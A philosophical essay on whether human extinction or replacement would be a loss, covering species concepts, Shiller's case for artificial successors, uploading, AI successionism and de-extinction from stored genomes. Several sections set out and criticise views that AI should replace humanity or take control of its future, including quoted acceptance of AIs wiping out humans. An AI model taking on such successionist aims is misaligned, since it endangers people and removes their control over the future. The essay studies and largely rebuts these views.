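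Much of the criticism concerns whether enhancement would take people out of the species. Agar defines a species by interbreeding and thinks radical enhancement has a good chance of creating barriers to reproduction. Blackford replies that these barriers would be mostly psychological and might be no greater than the existing ones between people of different cultures or classes. Ageless people might tend to marry one another, as rich people in Hollywood do, without leaving the species. Agar worries that people with very long lives would become terrified of accidents, lose their attachment to those they love, or cease to be the same individuals, but all of this could happen to people who still had children with ordinary humans.

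The survival of Homo sapiens is neither sufficient nor necessary for the survival of what Agar values. It isn't necessary because a small rearrangement of chromosomes could stop a population from breeding with everyone else while leaving its members' minds, bodies and lifespans unchanged. They would be a new species, but they would still enjoy activities such as learning chess.

Blackford also doubts that all humans share a rich set of values. If they do, those values may include a dislike of our limits, and they need not include remaining human. The philosopher Niko Kolodny asked why we shouldn't chafe at being confined to the merely human, and people who want to live for 500 years are expressing a human desire.

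Agar argues that if we stopped being human, we would lose particular things we have reason to love. Falao calls this argument circular, because being human doesn't oblige anyone to stay human. That is a little unfair, since Agar doesn't say that we should stay human because we are human. On Agar's argument, though, our concern is for the things we would lose, and the species is only a rough sign of where to find them.

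Cultural relativists face the question of why we shouldn't switch to a point of view from which the new way of life is good. Philosophical Disquisitions raises this question against Agar, who answers that boundaries between species are more likely to matter morally than boundaries between cultures, and that species can still share some values, such as avoiding pain. That may hold for humans and creatures from another planet. But in a line of 8,000 generations, there is no point where one species ends and the next begins, and each generation will find its parents' values easier to understand than many people today find those of a distant culture.

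Agar needs to claim only that enhancement *may* produce lives without value for us, because he relies on a precautionary principle on which a chance of a very bad outcome is enough reason to hold back. Neil Manson has pointed out that such principles are templates, and someone has to specify how bad the outcome must be, how strong the evidence for it must be, and what remedy follows. Without those details, precaution could equally favour enhancement, since unenhanced people may be unable to survive some future plague.

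Agar also argues that radical enhancement might produce "post-persons" whose moral status is above ours as ours is above that of cats. Anyone who could save only one from a burning building would then have to choose the post-person over the human. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews answers that beings with better moral judgement might treat us more considerately than we treat animals. The danger also arises only if ordinary humans live alongside the new species, so it would not arise if everyone's descendants changed together.

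Falao suggests that Agar could accept gradual changes over many generations. That would remove the alienation, since no parents would find their own children alien. It wouldn't preserve what we value, because chess and marriage might both be gone by generation 8,000. Agar can call this a loss by our standards, but a return to our way of life would be a loss by that generation's standards, and species-relativism has no third standard for judging which future is better. Like Williams's loyalty, species-relativism can support a human being's preference for a human future, but it doesn't make v(1,1) greater than v(0,1).

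### Anomaly and Irene

In *You're Probably Not Really A Speciesist* (2018), Travis Timmerman argues that people who call themselves speciesists would abandon the view once they saw what it implied. He imagines two girls, Anomaly and Irene. Anomaly has human parents, but a random mutation has changed her DNA so much that she could never have a child with a human. Only a laboratory test could distinguish her from other babies, though her mind will never develop beyond that of an average dog. Irene is a human with a similar mental disability. She is given a chemical cocktail that makes her look exactly like a dog but leaves her DNA intact.

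Anomaly isn't human if species depends on genes, and Irene isn't if it depends on the traits that genes produce. A speciesist must therefore give one of the girls a lower status than humans, which Timmerman thinks almost nobody would accept.

Jaquet agrees that both girls matter as much as anyone, but predicts that speciesists will call both of them human and reject any scientific definition that says otherwise. Perhaps speciesists ought to offer their own definition, but Timmerman's claim was about what they would do. Jaquet also isn't sure that they are obliged to offer one. He imagines Jim, who thinks free will matters morally, and Pam, who shows that every existing analysis of free will describes something that doesn't matter morally. Jim can reasonably conclude that the analyses fail to capture what free will is.

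Some people would give up a belief if they saw its implications, but Jaquet also doubts that this means they never held it. Timmerman gives the example of Keegan, a vegan who says it is wrong to eat any animal until he remembers that oysters feel nothing. It is natural to say that Keegan has changed his mind, so he must have held the belief before.

Speciesists have a better answer than refusing to define their terms, because they can define humans by ancestry rather than by genes or traits. Both girls have human parents, so both would count as human. Even the interbreeding definition may include Anomaly, although she can't have children with anyone around her. Blackford explains that this definition applies to populations, and that infertile individuals still belong through their families and their likeness to other members.

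Suppose that every child born from next year on has Anomaly's DNA but an ordinary human mind. These children can have children with one another but with nobody older. When the last of us dies, about a century later, *Homo sapiens* is extinct by the interbreeding test. Yet the schools, jokes, faces and families are the same as before, and nobody would notice the change without a DNA test. The boundary between the two species is sharp, so vagueness can't explain why nothing of value seems to be lost. This case is strong evidence that the ability to interbreed with us has no value of its own.

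If Dr Moreau gave everyone a dog's body but left their minds and DNA unchanged, the species would survive by a genetic test. But people could no longer play the violin, shake hands or take part in most sports, and many people would feel that something human had been lost, even if the new lives were just as happy. Visible form and the way of life that depends on it are more plausible things to value than genes. But both come in degrees, and Martians engineered to have bodies like ours could share them.

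Defining humans by ancestry fits our judgements about the two girls best, but it causes problems over 8,000 generations. If every child of human parents is human, then generation 8,000 is human too, and extinction by transformation can never occur. If every parent of a human is also human, then the fish we descend from were human. Someone who thinks species membership matters could require likeness to us as well as descent, but that would exclude Irene, who looks and thinks like a dog. The rule could be relaxed to cover anyone who is either like us or the child of people like us. This includes Irene and excludes generation 8,000, but Irene qualifies only because of who her parents are.

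## Artificial persons in place of human beings

Artificial persons would have no human parents and no human DNA, so they could succeed us without belonging to our line of descent. If they are conscious, are persons as fully as we are, and live well, then the most obvious objection to them, that nobody would be there to enjoy the future, does not apply. This is a large assumption, since nobody yet has a reliable way to tell whether a machine feels anything.

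### Shiller's case for stepping aside

Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that we should make way for such beings. The argument has four premises:

1. We will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we want, including consciousness, love and artistic insight.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out the faults that spoil human lives.
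3. When a fairly small sacrifice on our part would make later generations much better off, we ought to make it, even if that changes who will exist.
4. Land, energy and raw materials are limited, and would produce more well-being if we spent them on artificial persons instead of human beings.

Shiller concludes that once we can make such creatures, we should "engineer the extinction of the human race" and devote the resources to them.

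He takes the first two premises for granted and explains them only briefly. If artificial parts can do everything neurons do, we could build creatures that act as we do, and he thinks there would be considerable pressure to believe that they feel as we do. Evolution favoured whatever helped our ancestors survive, whether or not it made them happy, which is why we age, want what we can't have and treat each other cruelly. A designer would not have to build these faults into artificial persons.

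The argument's main moral claim is its third premise, which Shiller calls the Future Beneficence Principle. He derives it from the more easily accepted claim that we shouldn't benefit ourselves when future generations would lose far more than we gain. Suppose we pollute heavily. This also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so the people who suffer from the pollution in 2200 will owe their existence to it. If their lives are worth living, it hasn't left them worse off. Shiller argues that if the pollution is still wrong, it must be because we could have chosen a higher level of well-being for whoever comes next. We would be making the same choice if we had human children when we could have made happier artificial ones.

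It seems possible to condemn the pollution without going this far. People born into a ruined climate might complain that we used up things they had a right to, such as a habitable coast, though someone who would never have existed without the pollution is in an odd position to complain about it. Human children born into an ordinary world have no such complaint, and they can hardly object that we should have made somebody else instead. Shiller says sceptics could deny that we owe future generations much, and calls that view extreme. But it isn't extreme to think that we owe a great deal to whoever comes after us without being obliged to choose the happiest possible successors.

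He also argues that nearly every policy with distant effects does some harm, so we could hardly do anything if benefits to future people didn't count. But benefits can offset harms without giving us a duty to create anyone. For example, a child's prospect of a happy life may outweigh the risk of suffering without obliging a childless couple to have a child.

Shiller answers three objections. The first is that imperfection gives human lives depth. He replies that designers could include whatever imperfections are good for their creations, and that we would be remarkably lucky if we already had the ideal amount of misery. The second is that medicine might perfect human beings instead. He thinks it will probably be easier to create good artificial persons than to fix human beings, and that even perfect humans would need a lot of farmland. The third is that humans might add to the world's diversity,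 as gorillas do. He thinks artificial persons could be far more varied than we are, and adds that we could keep a token number of humans in small communities.

Suppose the Earth could support either 10 billion humans with a lifetime welfare of 50 each or 40 billion artificial persons with a welfare of 80 each.

| Who lives on Earth | Total welfare, in billions |
|---|---|
| 10 billion humans | 500 |
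| 40 billion artificial persons | 3,200 |
| 39.6 billion artificial persons and 100 million humans | 3,173 |

Keeping 100 million humans uses 1 per cent of the resources and lowers the total by less than 1 per cent. So even if all four premises are true, they strongly support having far fewer humans but give very little support to having none. Someone who thinks the species has modest value in itself could accept almost everything Shiller says and still reject extinction.

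Few philosophers seem to have answered Shiller in print. PhilArchive's list of citations for his paper has a single entry, by Finneron-Burns, though such lists are often incomplete. *Eigenism* (2026) responds to a similar utilitarian argument, that we should replace ourselves if digital minds are cheaper to run and easier to keep happy. It compares this with Parfit's "Repugnant Conclusion", on which a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with wonderful lives. The comparison doesn't fit Shiller's argument, in which our successors have better lives than we do. *Eigenism* proposes that new minds come to matter to us by becoming part of our existing society, not by multiplying. This is a reason to be wary of suddenly adding many strangers, but it gives no special place to *Homo sapiens*, since artificial persons who had lived among us for centuries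 would also be part of our society.

### Value, permission and loss

Replacing human beings with artificial persons raises three separate questions, which people often treat as one: whether the later world would be worse, whether it is permissible to bring that world about, and what people alive at the time would lose.

If artificial persons killed every human overnight and then lived exactly as well as our descendants would have, a personist who looked only at the later centuries would find nothing missing, so v(0,1) equals v(1,1). The killing would still be a crime against billions of persons with a right to live. If murderers move into their victims' house and raise delightful children there, the murders are no less wrong. Similarly, a government that sterilized everyone to make room for artificial persons would wrong each person it sterilized, however well things went afterwards.

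Shiller accepts much of this. He says his argument neither calls for suicide nor justifies forcing the change on people who object. Each generation could be smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He leaves open whether we have a duty to replace ourselves, and allows that people may have a right to natural children. He claims only that replacement is the good and decent thing for us to do as a species.

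With these limits, replacement seems unlikely ever to be complete. If 99 per cent of eight billion people had no children and the other 1 per cent had just enough to replace themselves, there would still be about 80 million humans a century later. If nobody may stop people from having children, extinction requires almost unanimous agreement, so a voluntary programme would probably produce a world of both humans and artificial persons. A company could build successors powerful enough to displace humans without their agreement, but Shiller's argument would not justify that.

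Replacement must also require comparatively little sacrifice from the living, and it could require a lot. Many people want children and grandchildren, and many want somebody to continue their work. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that making artificial successors could give our own lives more meaning. One of his reasons concerns what he calls a collective afterlife, in which human-like lives continue after we die. That might satisfy a physicist with an unfinished theory but would be little comfort to a couple who want a baby. If enough people felt as the couple do, Shiller's argument would fail even if the later world were just as good.

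### Uploads, new minds and distant strangers

Some successors might be uploads of particular human beings. Finneron-Burns quotes Bostrom's description of an upload as a mind transferred from a brain to a computer that emulates the brain's processes, with its memories, skills, values and consciousness intact. If everyone alive chose this and it worked, *Homo sapiens* would be gone, but nobody would have died. *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary on a proposal for artificial successors, calls this a "benign" form of human extinction. Sauchelli suggests that if some artificial minds could be "some of us", a future in which only they survive might not count as our extinction. The case separates species from persons unusually well, because the same individuals exist before and after. Anyone who thinks something is missing would have to say that it is the species itself or life in a human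 body.

Uploading might not preserve the person, though, even if the result looks the same. Suppose a clinic scans Ana's brain without damaging it, and an upload wakes up remembering Ana's childhood. Ana is still sitting in the chair. If the clinic then killed her, the upload's survival would be little comfort to her. A scan that destroyed her brain would leave no one in the chair to object, but it isn't obvious that this would be better for Ana. If uploads are only new minds with copied memories, everyone who chose to upload has died by mistake. The later world could still be as good as before, and the uploads would sincerely report that the procedure had worked.

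Newly made minds would not continue anyone's life, but they could make up for the value of the human lives that would otherwise have followed, as long as they exist because we have made room for them. Persons on another planet who would have existed anyway can't do this. Suppose that the persons on Earth are worth 100, any second population is also worth 100, and belonging to Homo sapiens adds no value. If artificial persons exist only because they replace human beings, the total stays at 100, but if the second population would have existed anyway, human extinction reduces the total from 200 to 100.

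| Who is left when humans are gone | Value if humans survive | Value if they don't | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful uploads of everyone alive | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| New minds who exist only if humans make way | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| New minds who would have lived alongside humans | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Persons on another planet who would have existed anyway | 200 | 100 | 100 |

The distant strangers are in both futures, so their value cancels out when we compare the two. If a man's daughter drowns, the loss is no smaller because a couple across town have a healthy girl. This holds regardless of who made the other persons or where they live, so artificial persons in our own cities would not compensate for our extinction if they would have lived there anyway. Martians who settle an empty Earth are a mixed case, since the settlers would have existed anyway but many of the children they raise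 here would not.

This is also why Shiller's argument depends on resources being scarce. If artificial persons could live on asteroids without taking anything from us, our extinction would free few resources for them, and a future with both populations would have more total welfare than one with artificial persons alone.

The discovery of other persons could change how important we seem. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, draw on the philosopher Guy Kahane's view that a thing's importance depends on how much it contributes to the value of the domain it belongs to. If nothing beyond Earth has value, life on Earth has enormous cosmic importance. If Earth is one of a thousand equally good planets, it contributes only a thousandth of the total. But the same amount of value is lost when we disappear either way, unless all that matters is that science or moral thought exists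 somewhere, in which case one inhabited planet would be as good as two.

### Finneron-Burns's refusal

Finneron-Burns uses the example of robots replacing humans to challenge people who oppose extinction because it would prevent good lives. Her robots don't catch diseases, feel no physical pain because they have no nerves, and have plenty of time for games. She asks what would be wrong with their replacing us if intelligence, art and flourishing are all that matter. She adds that human extinction is almost certain to happen eventually, so people who care only about those goods should perhaps worry less about delaying it and more about getting the robots ready in time. She cites Shiller as reaching a version of this conclusion.

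She rejects it herself because her definition of humanity requires human bodies. She therefore wants efforts to prevent existential risks to focus on preserving human beings and their abilities and flourishing, whereas Bostrom prioritizes technological maturity.

Finneron-Burns's appeal to the kinship we feel with our own kind is more convincing against newly made minds than against uploads. Suppose a grandmother uploads but still phones her family on Sundays and remembers their birthdays. Her family is unlikely to feel that she has left their kind. If every human uploads, and uploading preserves identity, Finneron-Burns has to say that humanity has ended even though everyone is still alive and their relationships continue.

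We also can't easily predict how people would feel about new minds. A woman whose teacher, best friend and husband were all artificial might feel much closer to them than to human strangers. If the kinship we feel is what matters, it could one day extend to some of our successors. Finneron-Burns could reply that only kinship based on species counts, but then she would need to explain why the woman's attachments to artificial persons don't.

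### Robots as a last resort

Lavazza and Vilaça regard human extinction as a great loss and want a plan to save part of what would be lost. They believe humans collectively have "absolute intrinsic value" as sentient, conscious and rational entities. They think humanoid robots might preserve some of this value if climate change or incurable viruses were slowly making extinction unavoidable. Their model is Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother plans to have a robot impersonate her daughter if the girl dies.

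Some robots would each learn a particular person's voice, posture, tastes and affections, and receive that person's memories as stories, images and sounds. Others would draw on typical or outstanding human experiences instead of copying one person. There probably couldn't be billions of robots, so somebody would have to decide whom to copy. Lavazza and Vilaça doubt that voting could settle this and would let a machine-learning algorithm choose, though people could decide democratically to rely on it.

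They expect the robot copies would probably not be conscious as we are, so in this case we can no longer assume that the successors are persons. They still think the robots would preserve part of humanity's value, because they could advance knowledge, treat one another well and perhaps restart conscious life. They place the robots' value between intrinsic and merely instrumental.

*AI Successors Worth Creating?* doubts that artificial successors would have much value if they were not conscious. Few of us would want extra years of life as a sleepwalker, even if we spent them playing the piano brilliantly and finishing a novel that nobody would ever consciously read. This seems right. A robot librarian would be valuable if conscious readers might arrive one day, but if none ever will, it is hard to say whom the library is for. The commentary finds the proposal much stronger if the successors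 are conscious.

Torres associated the proposal with "digital eugenics". In *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, Vilaça (2026) objects that he and Lavazza never advocated extinction or replacement, and only asked what to do if extinction were imminent and irreversible. That is a fair defence, since planning for extinction is not the same as wanting it. Vilaça and Lavazza compare a world with successors to a world with nobody, and don't claim that successors would be as good as us.

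However, if humans are valuable as conscious and rational beings, as Lavazza and Vilaça hold, conscious and rational robots would seem to be valuable in the same way. They discuss a warning from the bioethicist Timothy Murphy, who argued in 2016 that seeking the greatest benefits for our descendants could justify ending human life if the best available lives were no longer human. Lavazza and Vilaça can still treat replacement as a last resort out of respect for living people, but that reason doesn't give the species extra value.

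### People who welcome successors

The idea that we are creating our own successors is much older than the computer. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018) finds it in the work of Samuel Butler, George Eliot and Karel Čapek, among others. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Mind Children* (1988), and the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, in a 1994 article, suggested that it could be desirable under certain conditions for artificial minds to replace us.

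People who hold such views are now often called "AI successionists". The journalist Sigal Samuel defines them as people who think that artificial intelligence is our rightful heir and that we should hand the world over to it, even if we go extinct as a result. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that this label hides a larger group, who also expect posthumans to replace our species but want to become those posthumans themselves by uploading their minds or merging with machines. Both groups accept the end of *Homo sapiens*, but members of the second would survive it if uploading works, whereas the world successionists welcome might include no one now alive.

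Richard Sutton, who in 2025 received the Turing Award, the highest award in computer science, compares artificial minds to children. In an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asked whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, he said in part, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA". Perhaps there isn't, but the people the AIs killed would be persons, and killing persons is wrong whatever their DNA. The comparison with children doesn't justify the killing either, because parents may be glad for their children to outlive them without giving the children permission to kill them.

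The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella organizes symposia on what he calls a "worthy successor". In a report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, he defines this as an intelligence so powerful and wise that we would gladly let it determine the future of life instead of humanity. *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, a Vox newsletter, recounts his argument that consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe, a flame that humanity now carries, and that we should let AI spread it if AI can carry it further. But humanity could pass consciousness on to AI without dying out. The argument may support making conscious successors, but we would need a further reason to disappear, such as Shiller's claim about scarce resources.

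*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that some successionists, including Faggella, explicitly oppose tormenting or destroying humans, though they remain open to our being replaced. Others set conditions on who may succeed us. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* asks whether the successors would be conscious, whether they would be distinct individuals rather than something like a hive mind, and whether they would have art, philosophy and curiosity. A personist could adopt this list with few changes, since it mentions biology only as a clue to consciousness.

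People who welcome successors sometimes accuse their opponents of speciesism. By Elon Musk's account, Google's co-founder Larry Page once called him a speciesist for wanting to protect humanity from digital minds. Shiller more gently compares attachment to our species with biases in favour of our own sex or race. The charge would be fair against someone who ignored an artificial person's pain because it occurred in silicon, but it is much weaker against someone who would rather not create artificial persons at all. A couple who decide against a third child aren't discriminating against that child. Objecting to being killed by machines doesn't seem speciesist either, since the same people would presumably object just as strongly to being killed by humans.

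The successionists' motives are open to suspicion too. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that the risks of AI are painful to think about, so ideologies that present our replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable tend to spread because they relieve that discomfort. Like Shiller's point about bias, this is a reason to examine a belief more carefully, but it doesn't show that it's false.

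In October 2026 Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main system. Torres (2026) writes in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took this to mean that machines should replace us, and that the AI researcher Gary Marcus called it terrifying. Musk doesn't say in the post what should happen to humans afterwards, and a computer normally keeps its bootloader. Shapiro (2026) says in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* that he used to believe in replacement and still sees no scientific reason why humans must always be superior to machines, but that he now disagrees with those who support replacement. Superiority wouldn't settle whether machines should replace us, since we don't think that cleverer people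 may replace everyone else.

Other prominent people reject replacement outright. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in May 2026 that his company wants to build tools to help people, "not entities to replace them" (Torres, *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, 2026). Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) quotes a similar protest from Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, who wants AI to be "a tool that allows human flourishing". But if an artificial mind were a conscious person, it would be wrong to treat it merely as a tool. Anyone who wants only tools therefore has a good reason not to build artificial persons.

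Handing control of humanity's future to an all-powerful AI isn't extinction, because people could go on having human children under an artificial government. But once that government held all the power, humans might be unable to refuse replacement. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, reports that Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has denied that he or the company supports such a handover. Williams argues that Amodei's writing and other Anthropic leaders' statements suggest otherwise.

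## Humans recreated from stored genomes

After the last human dies, artificial persons or visiting Martians might decide to recreate human beings. Suppose the last human dies of old age, and 10,000 years later Martians find a complete record of human DNA, build living cells from it and raise human children. The children might not belong to *Homo sapiens*, even though it is natural to say that humanity is back. If they do belong to the species, their birth might undo our extinction, or it might mean that we had never quite gone extinct. Even if the species has returned, much of what disappeared with it may still be missing.

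In 2024 the University of Southampton announced that a team led by Peter Kazansky had written a complete human genome into a "memory crystal", a small disc of quartz glass in which a laser makes tiny structures that encode data. The university estimates that such crystals can last for billions of years. Kazansky's team added a visual key for finders who know none of our languages, and the disc went to an archive in an Austrian salt mine. The university suggested that the disc might serve as a blueprint for bringing humanity back, if science allows.

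### Kinds that return and individuals that don't

If a species is a kind defined by its properties, it can come back after going extinct. Finkelman compares this to gold in *Attack of the Clones*. If we destroyed every gold atom, gold would exist again as soon as another atom with 79 protons formed. On this view, the Martians' children are *Homo sapiens* if they have the right genes or traits, whatever happened in the 10,000 years before.

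But members of a species vary, and evolution depends on that variation, so it is hard to say which genes or traits define a species. Finkelman reports that most biologists and philosophers therefore deny that species have essences and think ancestry unites their members. The biologist Michael Ghiselin and the philosopher David Hull argued that a species is an individual, a single historical thing of which each organism is a part. Ghiselin compared species to firms, which persist while their employees come and go, and whose employees need not resemble one another. He also held that once an individual ceases to exist, it is gone for ever.

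Hull imagined a species of wild turkey that happened to evolve into birds genetically identical to the dodo. He thought biologists who classify by descent would have to call them a new species. An important difference is that these birds would match the dodo by coincidence, whereas the Martians' children would have their genes because we had them. If the person whose genome is in the crystal had had a different gene for eye colour, the children would have it too.

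Slater and Clatterbuck, in *A Pragmatic Approach to the Possibility of De-Extinction*, argue that even individuals can have gaps in their existence. For example, a watch that is taken apart and put back together is arguably the same watch. Hull had also argued that species must be continuous because nothing reproduces at a distance. Slater and Clatterbuck reply that this is true of normal reproduction, but that the dispute is about whether technology could provide another kind.

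Delord (2007), in *The nature of extinction*, thinks that just as a clone of Hitler would not be Hitler, a recreated species would be another species, partly because its environment would be different. Slater and Clatterbuck answer that the clone would still be human, and that bringing back a species requires only new members, not the old ones. This is a good reply for a clone with a human mother, but it is less decisive for the Martians. They have no human mothers or egg cells, so only the DNA sequence connects their children to us.

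### Seeds in winter

A species can survive without any living adults. The philosopher Alastair Gunn pointed out in 1991 that the whole population of an annual plant dies each year and leaves only seeds. He also imagined a species that gets through the winter as unfertilized eggs and sperm, and said nobody would think a new species evolved each spring. Slater and Clatterbuck mention a longer gap. In 2012, scientists reported growing fertile plants of a Siberian campion from fruit tissue that had lain in the permafrost for 30,000 years.

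According to *Meet the new mammoth, same as the old?* (Piotrowska 2018), Delord, by contrast, holds that even a baby from frozen eggs and sperm would not revive an extinct species. Piotrowska sides with Gunn, but thinks there must be a chain of reproduction between the old members and the new. She sets three conditions for reproduction. Some material from the parent must become part of the offspring, it must help the offspring develop the capacity to reproduce, and it must be of a kind that would pass to the next generation. The last condition excludes transplants, since a donated kidney dies with the person who receives it.

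The table applies her first condition to various things the Martians might find.

| What survives | What the Martians must supply | Unbroken material link |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen embryos | A womb | Yes |
| Frozen eggs and sperm | Fertilization and a womb | Yes |
| Frozen skin cells | An egg cell and a womb | Yes |
| A sequence in a crystal | DNA, an egg cell and a womb | No |

The crystal fails because it transmits information but no material. Piotrowska borrows an argument from the philosopher James Griesemer, who compares synthetic DNA to a copy of the *Mona Lisa*. An artist, not the original painting, produces the copy, and a technician likewise produces synthetic DNA. Gunn had asked whether a species could survive as a file on a floppy disk, and found it odd that it might go extinct when somebody erased the file.

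That sounds odd, but a rare annual plant could go extinct because somebody burned a packet of seeds in winter, when no grown plants were alive. The demand for shared material is also weaker than it looks. Piotrowska accepts DNA that scientists copy with the polymerase chain reaction, which separates the two strands of a molecule and builds a new partner for each. After 30 rounds, one molecule has become about a billion, and only two of them contain any of the original material. The rest are connected to it by a chain in which every molecule shares a strand with the one before. Our bodies are connected to our distant ancestors' bodies in a similar way. If none of the original material has to survive, it is hard to see why one break in the chain should matter so much when the sequence is preserved.

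If a hospital read the genome of a couple's dying embryo and built a new embryo with the same sequence, using synthetic DNA in a synthetic egg cell, the girl who grew from it could go to school, marry and have children. By Piotrowska's rule she would not belong to *Homo sapiens*, and almost nobody would believe that. Someone could say that she belongs because she has children with other humans, whereas the Martians' first children could have children only with one another. But that defines the species by interbreeding, and the Martians' children could presumably have had children with us too if we had still been alive.

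The children would be *Homo sapiens* under any definition based on genes, traits or the potential to interbreed. They might not be under a definition that requires an unbroken line of descent, depending on what counts as a break.

### Colossal's white wolves

The Martians would have a complete sequence to work from. The Dallas company Colossal Biosciences had much less when it announced in April 2025 that it had brought back the dire wolf, which died out more than 10,000 years ago. Its scientists compared DNA from dire wolf remains with gray wolf DNA, edited gray wolf cells and put the edited nuclei into dogs' egg cells. Dogs then gave birth to three pups. Lynch notes in *Colossal Disinformation* that the scientists made edits at 20 sites in 14 genes, out of nearly 2.5 billion letters of DNA, and that 15 of the edits were dire wolf variants. The pups' white coats came from other edits. Changes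 to the pigment genes that probably made dire wolves pale can make gray wolves deaf or blind, so the company disabled two other genes.

Many experts refused to call the animals dire wolves. Live Science's *Colossal's de-extincted 'dire wolf' isn't a dire wolf* explains that the ancestors of dire wolves and gray wolves separated about six million years ago. A specialist group of the International Union for Conservation of Nature, quoted by The Wildlife Society, saw no evidence that the pups resembled dire wolves and would not even call them proxies. Colossal uses the term "proxy dire wolves" in its *IUCN SSC Alignment*. Its chief science officer, Beth Shapiro, defended calling the animals dire wolves by defining species by appearance, but she has also acknowledged that they are gray wolves, according to Live Science's *'Our animals are gray wolves'*.

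Kluger (2026) reports in *Two New Dire Wolf Puppies Boost Colossal Biosciences' Quest* that the company has since produced two more pups, Baer, born in September 2026, and Ghost, born in October. Lynch, quoted about them in National Geographic's *What a New Litter of ‘Dire Wolves’ Reveals* (2026), says Colossal has made "a genetically modified gray wolf".

The critics seem to be right about the wolves. If the Martians had only a few fragments of our DNA and edited chimpanzee cells at 20 sites to produce upright, nearly hairless apes, nobody would say that humans had returned. But the objection is that the company copied too little, so it doesn't apply to a complete genome.

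Lynch accepts that de-extinction is possible when scientists have preserved cells, as they had for the bucardo, a wild goat from the Pyrenees. The last bucardo, Celia, died in 2000, and scientists cloned her from frozen cells. Lynch says that such methods extend an existing inheritance instead of approximating it. The crystal falls between Lynch's two categories because it stores the exact genome but no cells. A modified ape would become human somewhere between 20 edits and a complete human genome, though probably not at any exact point.

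### What a genome leaves out

The Martians would need much more than a DNA sequence. Finkelman compares DNA to a book of instructions divided into chapters, the chromosomes, and says that how the book is divided can change the instructions' effect. The chromosomes need a nucleus with the right enzymes, and the nucleus needs an egg cell whose machinery can make proteins. The embryo then needs a womb. Hormones, diet and stress during pregnancy influence which genes are active, and babies also acquire useful microbes from their mothers. Piotrowska repeats Beth Shapiro's example of young mammoths, which probably had to eat their mothers' dung before they could digest plants.

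Cloning is difficult even with frozen cells and surrogate mothers from a closely related species. Qureshi, in *Reversing extinction*, recounts that the scientists who cloned Celia transferred 208 embryos to female goats. Seven became pregnant, and one gave birth to a kid with a defective lung, who died within minutes. The Martians would have no close relatives of ours to use as surrogates except the great apes, if any were left, and a newborn human weighs nearly twice as much as a newborn chimpanzee. They would probably have to build an artificial womb and learn from the deaths of many human embryos or babies.

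One genome would not make a lasting population either. Copies of one woman could not have children with one another. With a man's genome, the Martians could make female versions by leaving out the Y chromosome and doubling the X, but any children would be as inbred as if one person were both parents. Colossal has a similar problem, because its five wolves come from two male gray wolves and the only one that looks female is infertile. The company's chief animal officer, Matt James, told National Geographic that the "gold standard" would be DNA from 50 wolves, though some captive breeding programmes start with 10 or 12 animals. The geneticist Pelegrí told the University of Wisconsin's Nelson Institute that a species with only 100 individuals left is already close to extinction.

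Estimates of how many people a population needs to survive come mainly from studies of long space voyages. In 2018 Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi calculated that a crew of 98 could survive a journey of over 6,000 years if it controlled who had children with whom. The anthropologist Cameron Smith had earlier proposed at least 14,000 people, partly to allow for disasters.

Smaller populations lose genetic variety faster. According to a standard formula, if N people have children together at random, the next generation keeps a fraction 1 − 1/(2N) of their genetic variety, measured as the chance that two randomly chosen copies of a gene differ. If the population stays the same size, each later generation keeps the same fraction of the variety in the one before it.

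| People in each generation | Variety left after 1 generation | Variety left after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 95.8% | 1.4% |
| 50 | 99.0% | 37% |
| 98 | 99.5% | 60% |
| 14,000 | almost 100% | 99.6% |

Even 12 founders would pass on most of their genetic variation if their descendants multiplied quickly, so a population that starts small is in less danger than one that stays small. Storage capacity wouldn't be the obstacle. A person's DNA has about six billion letters, counting the copies from both parents, and takes up 1.5 gigabytes at two bits per letter. The Southampton team says its largest crystals can hold 360 terabytes, enough for the genomes of about 240,000 people.

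A genome does not encode any particular language. Genie, a Californian girl whose father kept her in isolation until she was 13, later learned many words but never ordinary grammar. Children who have one another's company do better. When schools in Nicaragua brought deaf children together from the late 1970s, the children created a new sign language within a few years. If the Martians raised each child alone and in silence, the children might never become persons in the full sense. They would then be *Homo sapiens* without reason, like the victims of the Stupid Virus, but also modal persons, because a different upbringing would have made them persons.

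### Undone, or never finished

Delord sees a paradox in reviving a species. If the new organisms belong to the old species, it never really went extinct and there was only a gap between members. If the species was a process of reproduction, it ended when that process did, and the new organisms belong to something else. Either way, no species goes extinct and then returns. Slater and Clatterbuck avoid the paradox by calling a species extinct when it has no living members, whether or not it will have any again.

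*The extinction and de-extinction of species* (Siipi and Finkelman, 2017) distinguishes four ways to describe the result of such experiments. The table applies them to the Martians' children.

| Description | Are the children *Homo sapiens*? | Was the species extinct before them? | Is it extinct now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication | No, they are copies | Yes | Yes |
| Re-creation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
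| Non-extinction | Yes | No | No |
| Literal resurrection | Yes | Yes | No |

Siipi and Finkelman find that re-creation, the view that a species can be extinct while it has living members, doesn't fit any of the species concepts they consider. Replication suits people who think extinction is final and define species by actual interbreeding. Literal resurrection fits definitions based on overall similarity, but it requires giving up the idea that extinction is final.

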